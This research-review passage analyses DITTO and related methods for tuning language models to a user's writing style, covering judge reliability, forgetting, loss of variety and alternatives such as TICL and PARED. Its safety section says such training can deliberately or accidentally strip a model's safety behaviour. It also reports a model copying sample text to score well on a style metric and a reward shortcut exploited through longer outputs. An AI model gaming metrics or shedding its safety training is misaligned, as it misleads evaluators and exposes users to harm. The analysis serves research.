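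A larger test of prompting found a similar pattern. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, gave six models three product reviews by the same person and asked for another in that person's style. The consistency of the three reviews best predicted success across models, while the author's distinctiveness did not reliably matter. The way success was measured may partly explain the link with consistency. Success meant a small distance between the new review and the samples, and when the samples are close together, a text near one is near all of them.

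Still, consistency is a sensible criterion. If four of the seven demonstrations are terse notes to colleagues and three are long letters to relatives, the model has even fewer examples of each style to learn from. Shaikh and colleagues suggest sorting a larger collection into sub-styles and training a separate adapter for each.

Shaikh and colleagues also tested whether the chat model's own style was holding the other methods back. They ran few-shot prompting and SFT on the base version of Mistral, which has had no instruction training and so has no chat style to unlearn. Both methods did much worse than on the chat model, with few-shot prompting winning 9.4% of its comparisons with DITTO and SFT winning 10.4%. They conclude that a handful of demonstrations is too little to teach a model both to follow instructions and to write like the user. That is plausible, but DITTO ran only on the instruction-tuned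 model, so the test does not show how much worse DITTO would do from a base model.

### How far to trust the judge

All the benchmark results depend on GPT-4's ability to recognise an author. Shaikh and colleagues tested this on CMCC by pairing an author's text with one by another student on the same topic. In 950 comparisons, GPT-4 picked the right author 81.8% of the time. When the alternative was a zero-shot GPT-4 output, it picked the human text 98.8% of the time, so it doesn't simply favour its own writing.

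Random errors by the judge would make DITTO's lead look smaller than it is, because they pull every win rate towards 50%. With an error rate of 18.2%, a method that is really closer to the author in 80% of comparisons would score only 69%, and no method could score above 81.8%. DITTO scored 82.5% on CCAT, slightly above that limit, probably because the judge made fewer errors in easy comparisons, such as those with zero-shot outputs.

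Systematic errors are more worrying. The judge compares each output with the author's real answer to the same prompt, so on CMCC an output can win because it takes the author's side on marijuana, even if its style doesn't match. Outputs could also win by copying sentences from the demonstrations, and Shaikh and colleagues do not report how much text the two share. They also used GPT-4's judgments to choose DITTO's settings, which could favour outputs that GPT-4 in particular rates highly, although the participants in the user study preferred DITTO as well.

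Each CCAT prompt asks for an article that begins with the journalist's own opening, which may make the outputs look more personal than they would for an ordinary request. In *PersonalBench*, Sawant (2026) had a language model write blog posts with no information about the blogger other than the prompt, and a second model judged whether the blogger could have written them. The answer was yes for 50% of the outputs when the prompt was the first sentence of the real post, and for 22% when it was a neutral summary. Every method on CCAT had the same opening, so this doesn't explain DITTO's lead.

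Sawant also found that the judge accepted another post by the same blogger as the blogger's work 30% of the time, but accepted outputs from one of the prompting methods 36% of the time. This judge was a smaller model than the one in the DITTO benchmark and had a stricter task, since the DITTO judge only had to pick which of two texts was closer. Still, the result is a reason to test each new judge on texts by known authors before relying on its scores.

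### Later tests of DITTO

Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*, tested their judge more thoroughly. The judge, GPT-4o, was given five of the author's training texts and a list of style features to consider, and had to explain its reasoning before choosing. Its accuracy was 89.5% on CMCC and 90.1% on CCAT, or 80.5% on CCAT when the other journalist's article was on a similar subject. They then kept only the ten authors in each collection whom the judge identified most accurately, which raised its accuracy to about 97%.

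They retrained DITTO on Mistral 7B and used this judge to compare it with newer prompted models. They also compared every method's output with the author's real text, where 50% would mean the judge cannot tell the two apart.

| Method | Wins against DITTO, CMCC | Wins against DITTO, CCAT | Wins against the author, CMCC | Wins against the author, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | – | – | 25.0% | 10.0% |
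| Zero-shot GPT-4o | 9.0% | 21.0% | 2.5% | 6.0% |
| Few-shot GPT-4o | 42.5% | 76.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% |
| Few-shot Claude 3 Sonnet | 74.0% | 86.5% | 43.5% | 53.5% |

On the students' texts, the result for GPT-4o agrees with the original benchmark, in which DITTO was somewhat ahead of few-shot GPT-4. On news articles, DITTO had its largest lead over few-shot GPT-4 in the original benchmark, but few-shot GPT-4o beat it in three comparisons out of four.

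Several things changed at once, so the cause is hard to identify. This test used GPT-4o instead of the older GPT-4, added advice on style to the few-shot prompt, and covered different authors. The judge also compared outputs with the training texts, which were in the few-shot prompt, instead of with the real article for the test prompt.

Claude 3 Sonnet beat DITTO on both collections. Its result on CCAT deserves less weight, because it won 54% of comparisons there without examples, and Cho and colleagues suspect that the articles were in its training data. That is less of a concern on CMCC, where Claude won only 12% without examples.

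The original paper does not compare DITTO's outputs with the real author's writing. Cho and colleagues made this comparison, and DITTO won 25% and 10% of the time, so the judge could usually tell the two apart. They chose authors with a recognisable style, which makes any failure to match it easier to notice. With a less distinctive author, the judge might mistake DITTO's output for the author's writing more often.

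This is only partly an independent replication, because Hyundong Cho also co-wrote the DITTO paper. If anything, that makes the unfavourable result more credible.

In a second retraining, by a separate group, *HyPerAlign* (Gârbacea and Tan, 2025) trained one DITTO model per author on the published training texts. The paper's own method has a language model describe the user's style in up to ten statements and then puts these into a prompt. With the same Mistral 7B as DITTO, this method won about 67% of comparisons on both collections. With GPT-4, it won 97% on CMCC and 55% on CCAT.

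These numbers are hard to interpret because the judge received the same statements as its criteria, so a method that follows them is bound to do well. Gârbacea and Tan acknowledge this and add an evaluation based on the authors' own texts, but their main win rates use the statements.

One of their examples shows the problem. The demonstrations are about ice cream, and the task is to write an email inviting people to Thanksgiving dinner. The prompted model's email includes "Be there or be a melted ice cream cone!", a line that is quoted in one of the statements as typical of the user's humour. DITTO's email opens with the user's "Hey folks!" and is otherwise rather plain. A judge with that list of statements would naturally prefer the first email, but the joke makes no sense in a dinner invitation, and the user might well prefer the second.

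Both groups trained DITTO on Mistral 7B, a model from 2023, and Shaikh and colleagues did not test other model families or sizes. The evidence that DITTO improves on SFT and few-shot prompting of the same model therefore comes from one model. A newer model might imitate the user better after SFT, leaving DITTO less to correct, or it might just as easily have a more uniform chat style, leaving DITTO more to correct. The later tests show that a prompted commercial model can beat a small model trained with DITTO, so a user who can choose freely between them should try prompting first.

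### How well newer models imitate an ordinary writer

Training a model on someone's emails is only worthwhile if prompting falls short, and recent tests suggest that prompting usually does. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) tested whether models could imitate more than 400 ordinary authors, given a few texts by each author and a neutral summary of what to write. The models struggled to reproduce the authors' styles. They did better on news and emails than on blogs and forum posts, according to Gupta and Ishihara's account of the results.

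Gupta and Ishihara's study and Sawant's both use LUAR, rather than a language model, as the main judge. LUAR is a network that turns texts into vectors and places texts by the same person close together. Its developers trained it on Reddit posts. On the Amazon reviews in Gupta and Ishihara's study, which have around 700 words each, LUAR places two reviews by one author closer together than two by different authors about 96% of the time. On Sawant's shorter blog posts, it does this 76% of the time when comparing one post with another, and 96% when comparing five posts with five others.

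Sawant used posts by 50 bloggers and had Qwen 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, write 1,000 new ones. Real posts by the same blogger had an average LUAR similarity of 0.756, and posts by two different bloggers averaged 0.626. When the model was given no personal information, its posts scored 0.484 against the target blogger's. Adding five sample posts to the prompt raised this to 0.508, only about 9% of the way from 0.484 to 0.756.

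The outputs resembled the target blogger's writing less than a random other blogger's writing did. The prompts did have an effect, since LUAR comparisons between outputs usually identified which blogger an output was meant to imitate. But even outputs for different bloggers had a similarity of 0.858, so the model's own style dominated them all.

Gupta and Ishihara tested stronger models, all available by January 2026. They selected the 100 most consistent of 2,144 Amazon reviewers, which should make imitation easier, and asked each model to write reviews in product categories that the sample reviews didn't cover. They counted a review as a success if its LUAR distance from the samples was below 0.265, the value that best separates pairs of texts by the same author from pairs by different authors.

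| Text compared with the author's samples | Average distance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.30 | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.45 | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.46 | 0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.48 | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.49 | 1.5% |

For comparison, the average distance is 0.20 between two reviews by the same person and 0.37 between reviews by different people. Detailed style instructions barely helped most models and made Grok noticeably worse.

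Gemini's apparent success came largely from copying. With the simpler prompt, 743 of its sentences exactly matched a sentence in the samples, and 690 still did with the detailed prompt, which included an instruction not to copy. Claude had between 11 and 17 exact matches. When Gupta and Ishihara compared each reviewer's first three reviews with the other three, they found only 58 in total. Gemini also reused reviewers' sentences with only the product name changed. So a model can do well on a measure of style by reusing the user's text, and a model trained on seven emails could do the same.

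LUAR is also an imperfect measure. It was trained on text written by people, so its scores may reflect traces of machine writing that human readers don't notice. An email's recipients would probably care more about an odd greeting than about a slight shift in the frequency of common words. An email can therefore satisfy the user despite a low LUAR score, and plagiarized text can still get a high one.

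All three tests used only prompting. Sawant suggests that closing the gap will probably require training, for example with LoRA, but did not try it. Applying LUAR to DITTO's outputs for the 20 benchmark authors and counting copied sentences would be a simple way to test whether training on demonstrations changes the model's underlying style or only removes its most obvious phrases.

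## What the model loses outside the demonstrated task

A user who has trained a model on their emails may later ask it for something quite different, such as a short program. Shaikh and colleagues tested the DITTO model of one randomly chosen student from CMCC on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems. Mistral 7B solved 31% of the problems at the first attempt before DITTO training and 13% after it. That drop of about 30 problems is too large to be due to chance. The researchers also observed that DITTO models often refused to write programs at all, with replies such as "I have no idea how to write code."

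That reply is strange for a chat model but natural for a student, so the model may have kept some of the ability and be imitating someone who can't program. The score doesn't distinguish refusals from faulty programs. There is also no score for the model after the SFT warm start alone, so it is unclear whether SFT or DPO caused the decline.

### How seven prompts affect all the others

The model uses the same weights for every prompt. As in likelihood displacement, a token's score depends on the overlap between its output vector and the model's internal vector $h$ for the text so far. Take the point where the user's email and the model's attempt first differ, with "Hi" in one and "Dear" in the other. A training step on this pair raises the score of "Hi" and lowers that of "Dear" by changing their output vectors. For another prompt, with internal vector $h'$, the same change shifts the scores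 by

$$\Delta z(h')=\eta\,\langle h,h'\rangle\,(e_w-e_l)$$

$e_w$ and $e_l$ select the preferred and dispreferred tokens, and $\eta$ combines the learning rate, β and the pair's weight. The update therefore lowers the score of "Dear" on every prompt whose vector has a positive dot product with $h$. If another prompt's vector has the same length as $h$ and a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, lowering the score by 1 on the email prompt also lowers it by 0.6 on the other prompt. That nearly halves the odds of "Dear" there against any token whose score is unchanged. LoRA usually changes matrices deeper inside the model, but those changes also affect every input that resembles the training inputs.

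Fine-tuning on requests for emails could also change how the model responds to requests for programs, because both call for a reply to a user and chat training gave the model similar habits for both. Training it out of "I am writing to inform you" could plausibly also weaken its habit of answering as a capable assistant.

The DPO loss doesn't prevent the model from losing abilities outside the demonstrated task. The reference model restrains changes only on the prompts in the batch, which in DITTO are the user's seven prompts, so the loss would be the same even if the model could no longer write Python at all.

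### Switching the adapter on only when it helps

To remedy this loss, Shaikh and colleagues decide for each request whether to use the LoRA adapter. They prompt the original Mistral model with the user's demonstrations and the new task, and its output determines whether the specialised or the general model handles the request. With this router, the HumanEval score returned to 31%.

The 31% score is evidence only that the router sent the coding problems to the general model. A router that always chose the general model would also score 31%, and the test doesn't measure how often the router correctly switches the adapter on for an email. The test also involved only one author and one benchmark, and a Python function is easy to tell apart from a student's essay.

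Mixed requests are harder to route. An email that explains a spreadsheet formula to a colleague needs both the user's voice and the general model's skill, but the router can provide only one. For many users, a simpler rule would work just as well, such as loading the adapter only for drafting emails in a mail program.

### Demonstrations that the model would rarely write

Bilibili, a Chinese video platform, had a related problem when training a small chat model (1.9 billion parameters) to refuse unsafe requests. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of building the DPO pairs. The first paired a human-written refusal with the model's own response as the negative, as DITTO does in its online comparisons. The team found that this inflated the refusal rate and caused catastrophic forgetting, a severe loss of abilities from earlier training. The second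 instructed the model to refuse and used its own refusal as the preferred response. This avoided both side effects, so the team adopted it.

Li and colleagues blame the high perplexity of the human refusals. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average negative log-probability per token, so it is high for text that the model would rarely write. Training on such text produces larger gradients. When training raises the log-probability of a token that has probability $p$, the gradient with respect to that token's score is proportional to $1-p$. This factor is 0.05 for a token the model expects with 95% probability and 0.95 for one it expects with 5%, so the second gradient is 19 times as large.

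The report gives no figures for this comparison, and its one example suggests another possible cause. The human refusal apologises and invites a different question without mentioning what the user asked, so it would fit any request. The model's own refusal explains why it won't help create a computer virus. A model that learns to prefer the generic refusal can satisfy the preferences in the training pairs by refusing everything, regardless of perplexity.

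Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of perplexity better in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*. They used SFT with LoRA adapters to train models on MBPP, a set of programming problems, with answers written by people, generated by the model itself, or rephrased by the model from the human answers. They then tested the models on other tasks, such as mathematics and science questions.

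| Training answers | Perplexity under Llama 3 8B | Other tasks, Llama 3 8B | Other tasks, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 4.83 | −34.7% | −38.2% |
| Rephrased by the model | 1.69 | −5.3% | −3.2% |
| Written by the model | 1.16 | +3.1% | −8.1% |
| Human-written, unlikely tokens masked | – | −0.2% | +0.4% |

The last row is the most convincing, because skipping 20% to 24% of the tokens removed almost all of the damage. Those models trained on the human answers, but the loss skipped every token with a perplexity above 2.5 (a probability below 0.4). The first row also shows that SFT alone can cause heavy losses on other tasks, even with LoRA, so DITTO's warm start could explain part of the drop on HumanEval.

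A personal email may be even less likely under the model than a human-written program. The 200-token email from the earlier examples, with a log-probability of −400, has a perplexity of $e^2\approx 7.4$. Masking the unlikely tokens is a poor remedy here because they carry the user's style. It would probably remove much of "Be there or be a melted ice cream cone".

Bilibili's solution is easier to adapt. The user can ask the model they are about to train for a draft, change whatever sounds wrong, and use the result as a demonstration. It will contain more of the model's phrasing, so training has to change the model less, but it will also contain less of the user's voice. Someone whose style is far from a chat model's can expect more forgetting, and has more reason to restrict the adapter to the task it was trained for.

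### Whether the model's own samples protect it

Training data is on-policy if the current model generated it and off-policy if it came from elsewhere. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning with SFT on Llama and Qwen models in *Retaining by Doing* and found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting. They attribute this to its on-policy data, not its KL penalty, and suggest that approximately on-policy data may be enough to reduce forgetting.

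DITTO's negatives are close to on-policy, but its demonstrations are off-policy. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared four methods of training a model on science questions. Two used the model's own answers, and two used answers from outside the model. In each pair, one method used negatives and the other didn't. Both on-policy methods retained more of the model's other abilities, and using negatives made little difference.

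None of the four methods combined preferred responses from a user with negatives from the model being trained, as DITTO does. The off-policy method with negatives took both its preferred responses and its negatives from another model. DITTO's forgetting is probably closer to SFT's, because most of its preferred responses come from the user and the effects of fresh negatives largely cancel.

Shenfeld and colleagues also looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting. The best one was the KL divergence from the original model $\pi_0$ to the trained model $\pi$, measured on the new task's prompts:

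$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log\pi_0(y\mid x)-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

One way to predict forgetting is to measure how far training has lowered the log-probability of the original model's outputs. A curve fitted to this measure explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in language models. The size of the weight changes predicted forgetting much less well. DITTO uses the model's own outputs as negatives in order to lower their log-probability, so if this "forgetting law" holds for personal models, DITTO will cause some forgetting.

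A user can easily estimate the KL for a personal model by having the original chat model write a few emails and measuring how much their average log-probability falls with the adapter on. A fall of 40 means a KL of about 40. But nobody has established which values are harmful, and Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why the relationship holds.

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) challenges the idea that off-policy training must cause forgetting. It repeated several SFT experiments with lower learning rates and smaller batches. For a Qwen model learning to use software tools, these settings lowered its score on the new task by 1 percentage point but left its score on earlier abilities 9.3 points higher than the original settings did. In another experiment, SFT on Llama matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no forgetting.

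The gentler settings didn't always work. On bar exam questions, SFT's best compromise between learning and forgetting still lost 9.9 points on other tasks, while an on-policy method lost 5.4 and learned more. *RL's Razor* also already covered dozens of settings for each method. So settings explain a lot of the reported forgetting, but probably not all of it.

Shaikh and colleagues chose DITTO's settings by how closely the outputs matched the author, without checking what else the model could do. Joshi and colleagues warn against this practice. A lower SFT learning rate might have preserved more coding ability while matching the author's style almost as well, but this is only a guess, because Joshi and colleagues tested neither DPO nor LoRA.

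They also found that most of the losses appeared when the model had to write something, such as code, solutions to mathematics problems or replies to unsafe requests. Multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable, so a multiple-choice test could miss most of the damage to a personal model.

Another option is to rehearse the old abilities during training. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) does this by mixing the model's own outputs for earlier tasks into the new training data. In its hardest test, ordinary SFT on a sequence of tasks lowered scores on earlier tasks by an average of 13.93, compared with 2.29 when using a 1% replay budget. DITTO's replay comparisons do the opposite, since they use old outputs as negatives. A DITTO user could add an SFT term on the original model's answers to a few unrelated requests, including some for code, but this combination still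 needs testing.

### Loss of variety

A personal model can also become repetitive. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed two versions of Olmo 3, an open 7B model, through their training. At each stage they sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much those answers differed in meaning. The table shows each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety.

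| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The Think version lost most of its variety during SFT, where its data came from only two teacher models. The Instruct version learned from a broader mix of sources and lost more during DPO. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the stage at which a model loses variety depends on the data as well as the method. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also finds that SFT can increase or decrease variety, depending on the model and the dataset.

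With personal emails, some loss of variety is the goal. The user wants their own greeting every time, but not the same joke or the same three points. How much variety DITTO removes is hard to predict, because seven emails by one person are a far narrower source than two teacher models, but 40 small DPO steps are far less training than Olmo received.

An easy way to check for lost variety is to sample ten emails for one new prompt with the adapter on and ten with it off. The comparison should focus on content, because in the Olmo study the meanings converged while the wording often stayed as varied or became more so. On story prompts, 16 samples from the base model contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories, compared with about 2.6 for the fully trained models. A judge still preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time, so a win rate wouldn't reveal the loss of variety.

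### Safety behaviour

In their ethics statement, Shaikh and colleagues warn that they expect DITTO to be especially useful for "un-alignment", or removing a model's safety training. They offer no measurements, but the concern follows from the design, because the user's demonstrations alone define what counts as better. Demonstrations of harmful content train the model in the same way as demonstrations of short emails.

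Fine-tuning can also weaken safety behaviour unintentionally. Joshi and colleagues cite earlier work by Qi and colleagues that reported this for ordinary fine-tuning. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, the models were learning only science, tool use or law, but the tests on harmful requests and on attempts to bypass safety training were among those where aggressive settings did the most damage. DITTO could have a similar effect, because it trains the chat model away from its habitual outputs, which include polite refusals, and none of the seven emails trains it to keep refusing.

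*When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) found similar losses in reward models fitted to individual users' preferences. On two of three datasets, the models became substantially worse at judging both safety and reasoning, which the paper calls a "personalization tax". On the third, where users' preferences left little room for personalisation, the models' judgement hardly changed. Reward models only score text, so the effect may differ in size for a model that writes emails.

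Personalizing a model can make it less safe even without training. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) tested chat agents that store harmless memories about their user without changing the model's weights. In most categories, harmful requests succeeded more often with the memories than without them. Safety fell most in agents with detailed memories and less in those with more abstract ones.

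Routing limits accidental loss of safety training by using the adapter for only a minority of requests, but it can't stop a user who controls the adapter from deliberately removing that training. A company that trains adapters for its customers would have to test each one for both too few and too many refusals, given Bilibili's experience, and keep a separate safety filter that the customer's training can't change.

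## Other ways to use the same few examples

DITTO stores what it learns from seven emails in an adapter. The same emails could instead be put in a prompt, or used to train a separate scoring function or to help the model train itself. Some of these alternatives need no access to the model's weights, while others have only been run on hundreds or thousands of demonstrations.

### Examples in the prompt

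Few-shot prompting puts the seven emails in front of every request, without any training. At 200 tokens per email, this adds about 1,400 tokens to each request. The user can swap an email at any time, and the model keeps its other abilities because its weights stay the same. Prompting also works with commercial models that users can only reach through an API. On Mistral 7B, it performed worse than both SFT and DITTO, but stronger models make much better use of the examples.

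Neither of two common refinements helped when Cho and colleagues tested them. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model first writes a style guide based on the examples, then follows it with the examples still in the prompt. On the students' texts, this lowered GPT-4o's win rate against DITTO from 42.5% to 41.0% and Claude 3 Sonnet's from 74.0% to 71.5%. OPRO, in which a model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions and keeps the best-scoring version, did far worse. Its instructions included sensible advice, such as using rhetorical devices and simple sentences, but its outputs never beat the author's real text.

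General advice about a style is therefore a poor substitute for examples of it. Gârbacea and Tan got better results with style descriptions, but the judge that evaluated those results had also read the descriptions.

### Failed attempts in the prompt

TICL (Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning), the method that Cho and colleagues propose, carries DITTO's idea over to prompting. The model still writes attempts that rank below the user's texts, but they go into the prompt as bad examples instead of serving as negatives for DPO. The loop has four steps:

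1. Set one demonstration aside, put others in the prompt, and have the model write its own response to the task.
2. Show the model this attempt next to the user's text. Ask it to explain the differences in style and to decide whether the attempt is already consistent with the user's writing.
3. If it isn't, store the attempt and the explanation with that demonstration, so that later prompts can include them.
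4. Move on to the next demonstration, and go through the whole set four times. At regular intervals, test the prompt on two more texts by the same author, and keep the version that does best.

TICL sets one demonstration aside and has the model attempt that task without seeing the user's answer, so each attempt shows how the model handles a new task. DITTO lacks this advantage because its model has already trained on the email it is trying to match.

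The prompt can become long. Seven demonstrations and four passes produce up to 28 attempts. If each email and attempt has 200 tokens and each explanation has 100, the full prompt has about 9,800 tokens, seven times as many as the emails alone. Prompt caching, which lets a provider reuse its work on repeated text, reduces the cost.

| Model and texts | Few-shot against the author | TICL against the author | TICL against DITTO |
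|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, CMCC | 21.0% | 31.0% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4o, CCAT | 25.5% | 28.0% | 82.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, CMCC | 43.5% | 54.5% | 79.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, CCAT | 53.5% | 57.0% | 91.5% |

TICL won 76.6% of its comparisons with DITTO on average, but plain few-shot prompting of the same two models won 69.9%. Most of TICL's lead over DITTO therefore comes from using stronger models with examples in the prompt. TICL's failed attempts and explanations add about 7 points.

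The comparison also favours TICL in other ways. TICL chose its prompt using two validation texts per author, with a language model as judge, as in the final evaluation. Its request for explanations lists the same eight aspects of style as the judge's instructions, from length to choice of words, while DITTO uses no such list. But Cho and colleagues resampled DITTO outputs that were repetitive or contained stray formatting marks, which spared DITTO some losses from flaws that a real user would notice.

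A fair test would run DITTO and TICL on the same model, but TICL needs a model that can handle long prompts. In preliminary experiments with Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini, the models kept imitating the attempts that the prompt labelled as bad. Cho and colleagues give no win rates for these experiments. DITTO is still the better-supported choice for someone limited to a small model.

### Which parts of TICL matter

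Cho and colleagues removed parts of TICL one at a time and compared the outputs with the students' real texts. They also gave each model the finished prompt that the other had produced.

| Version | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Full TICL | 31.0% | 54.5% |
| No examples for the first attempts | 28.5% | 52.0% |
| No explanations | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| Last prompt instead of the best one | 22.5% | 54.0% |
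| No attempts or explanations (few-shot) | 21.0% | 43.5% |
| Finished prompt from the other model | 18.3% | 42.5% |

Adding failed attempts without explanations gained only 2.5 points over few-shot prompting for each model. Each win rate comes from 150 outputs, so the standard error is roughly 4 points, although Cho and colleagues report smaller ones. The explanations account for about three quarters of the total gain. A bad example in a prompt apparently helps little unless the prompt also explains what is wrong with it, whereas in DPO the gradient provides that information.

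For GPT-4o, using the last prompt instead of the best one removed almost all of the gain. Adding more failures to a prompt can therefore make it worse, and someone without spare texts for validation may gain little from TICL.

The last row supports DITTO's choice of negatives. GPT-4o did worse with Claude's finished prompt than with plain examples, and Claude did slightly worse with GPT-4o's. Swapping only the model that writes the explanations made almost no difference. The attempts seem to help because they show the model's *own* habits, so users may have to rebuild their prompt when a provider replaces the model.

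### A separate reward model

DITTO's reward exists only as a ratio between two language models' probabilities. A separate reward model can score any response. With those scores, the user can pick the best of several outputs from a model whose weights they can't change. The reward model can also score responses to new prompts, so reinforcement learning isn't limited to the seven prompts with demonstrations. If the reward is simple enough, a person can read which qualities it scores highly.

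The obvious way to build a reward model from demonstrations is to train a classifier to tell them from the model's samples. Sun and van der Schaar warn that such a classifier may learn where a text came from instead of how good it is, since a particular verb or format can reveal the source without making the response better. In *InverseRLignment*, they first run SFT on the demonstrations, then train the classifier to distinguish the SFT model's outputs from those of the initial model. Because the two models are closely related, their outputs have fewer irrelevant differences.

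This resembles DITTO's intermodel comparisons, since it also ranks a later version of the model above an earlier one. The ideal classifier's score, up to a constant, is

$$r(x,y)=\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)-\log\pi_0(y\mid x)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the initial model. Anyone with both models can compute this number directly, without training a classifier. For example, if SFT raises the share of emails that open with "Quick one" from 3% to 30%, the opening adds $\log 10\approx 2.3$ to the score.

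Sun and van der Schaar used GPT-4 responses as demonstrations, 25,600 for the harmlessness task and 42,700 for the helpfulness task. They sampled many responses from the SFT model and kept the one with the highest reward. GPT-4 judged each comparison as a win, loss or tie.

| Best-of-N with the demonstration reward against | Harmlessness: won / lost | Helpfulness: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the SFT model | 67.7% / 17.6% | 93.2% / 2.9% |
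| Best-of-N with a reward from labelled preferences | 42.2% / 22.7% | 31.8% / 38.3% |

Demonstrations can therefore produce a reward about as good as one from labelled preferences, at least when there are tens of thousands of demonstrations. In a simpler test, Sun and van der Schaar used DPO to rank the demonstrations above the initial model's samples. This worked better on both tasks than DPO on the labelled preference pairs. The result supports the idea behind DITTO and SPIN at a much larger scale.

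The warning about origin applies less to personal writing, where the output should look as if the user wrote it. Some signs of origin are still irrelevant, such as an email signature or the events of a particular week. When there are few demonstrations, one benefit of using the SFT model's outputs as positives is that the model can produce any number of them for new prompts. But these outputs contain only what the model learned from the seven emails during SFT, including any sentences it copied.

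### A reward that people can read

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) restricts the discriminator to a few named features. Its method, PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations), describes each response by eight numbers. Two are scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from a 27-billion-parameter language model, one is length, and the others measure how much of the text belongs to each of several topics. A logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products estimates the probability that a response is a demonstration. The reward is the logarithm of that probability.

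PARED trains the policy to increase this reward using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. It keeps refitting the discriminator on recent samples so that the reward reflects how the current policy still differs from the demonstrations.

The main tests used a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and demonstrations written by GPT-5.1, half for adults and half for children. A Gemini model compared each trained model's answers with those of the original chat model. Win rates exclude ties.

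| Method | Demonstrations | Started from the chat model | Started from the SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, demonstrations over saved samples | 4,000 | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| RL on helpfulness and harmlessness only | 4,000 | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 4,000 | 72.1% | 85.8% |
| PARED without the length feature | 4,000 | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| PARED | 500 | 64.6% | 65.5% |

SFT alone reached 79.0% with 4,000 demonstrations and 57.9% with 500. The method in the first row is close to DITTO's main idea, although it did not refresh its samples during training. It failed when training started from the chat model but added 3 points after SFT, which fits DITTO's use of a warm start. PARED did somewhat better than DPO after SFT, but the two were not compared head to head and their 95% confidence intervals overlap.

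The method in the second row rewards higher scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, regardless of the demonstrations' style. Starting from the chat model, it did as well as PARED with all eight features, so the scoring model may account for most of PARED's gain there. After SFT, PARED was well ahead on Qwen, but on a Gemma model the simple reward reached 75.9% and PARED only 61.8%. It is therefore unclear how much the learned weights contribute in general.

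Reranking doesn't require training the policy, but it helped less. Wiliński and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B write 16 answers per prompt, then compared the highest-reward answer with a random one of the others. The highest-reward answer won 62.7% of comparisons for children and 54.1% for adults, though the result for adults is compatible with chance. The 16 answers were often similar, which limited how much reranking could help.

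### A shortcut in the reward

The readable features proved useful when training went wrong. In one experiment, Wiliński and colleagues fitted the discriminator once and then left it unchanged. The average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The discriminator's coefficients explain why. Length, divided by 2,048, had a coefficient of 2.57 for adults, and its square had one of 2.75. If nothing else changed, the growth in length would add

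$$2.57\,(0.72-0.28)+2.75\,(0.72^2-0.28^2)\approx 2.3$$

to the log-odds that a response is a demonstration, which makes the odds about ten times higher.

By the end, the fixed discriminator scored a random demonstration above a random model output only 7.6% of the time. Refitting the discriminator during training kept responses near 648 tokens and gave a win rate of 85.8%, compared with 58.1% when it was fixed.

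DITTO's fresh negatives serve the same purpose. In PARED, refitting mattered much less once Wiliński and colleagues removed length from the features. The fixed discriminator then reached 83.7% after SFT, a point below the refitted one, so removing a misleading feature can work almost as well as updating the reward.

PARED in this form would not suit seven emails. Its discriminator has 44 coefficients besides the constant, more than six for every email, so it could separate the emails from the model's attempts by fitting coincidental differences. The eight features also measure almost nothing about voice. A user could choose features such as sentence length and the presence of a greeting, and leave out the squares and products of features. This might work for reranking, but the smallest set in the experiments had 500 demonstrations, all written by a language model.

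### The prompted model as teacher

Self-distillation trains a model so that it no longer needs the examples in its prompt. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) calls its version Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT). One copy of the model, the student, is given only the request, while another copy, the teacher, is also given the demonstration for that request and an instruction to answer in its own way.

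The student generates a response, and the teacher computes the probability of each possible next token at every point in it. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, because keeping the teacher fixed gave worse results and using the student's latest weights for the teacher made training unstable.

This has the same form as the reward behind DITTO's pairs. Shenfeld and colleagues show that the ideal version of their method maximises

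$$r(x,y,c)=\log\pi(y\mid x,c)-\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

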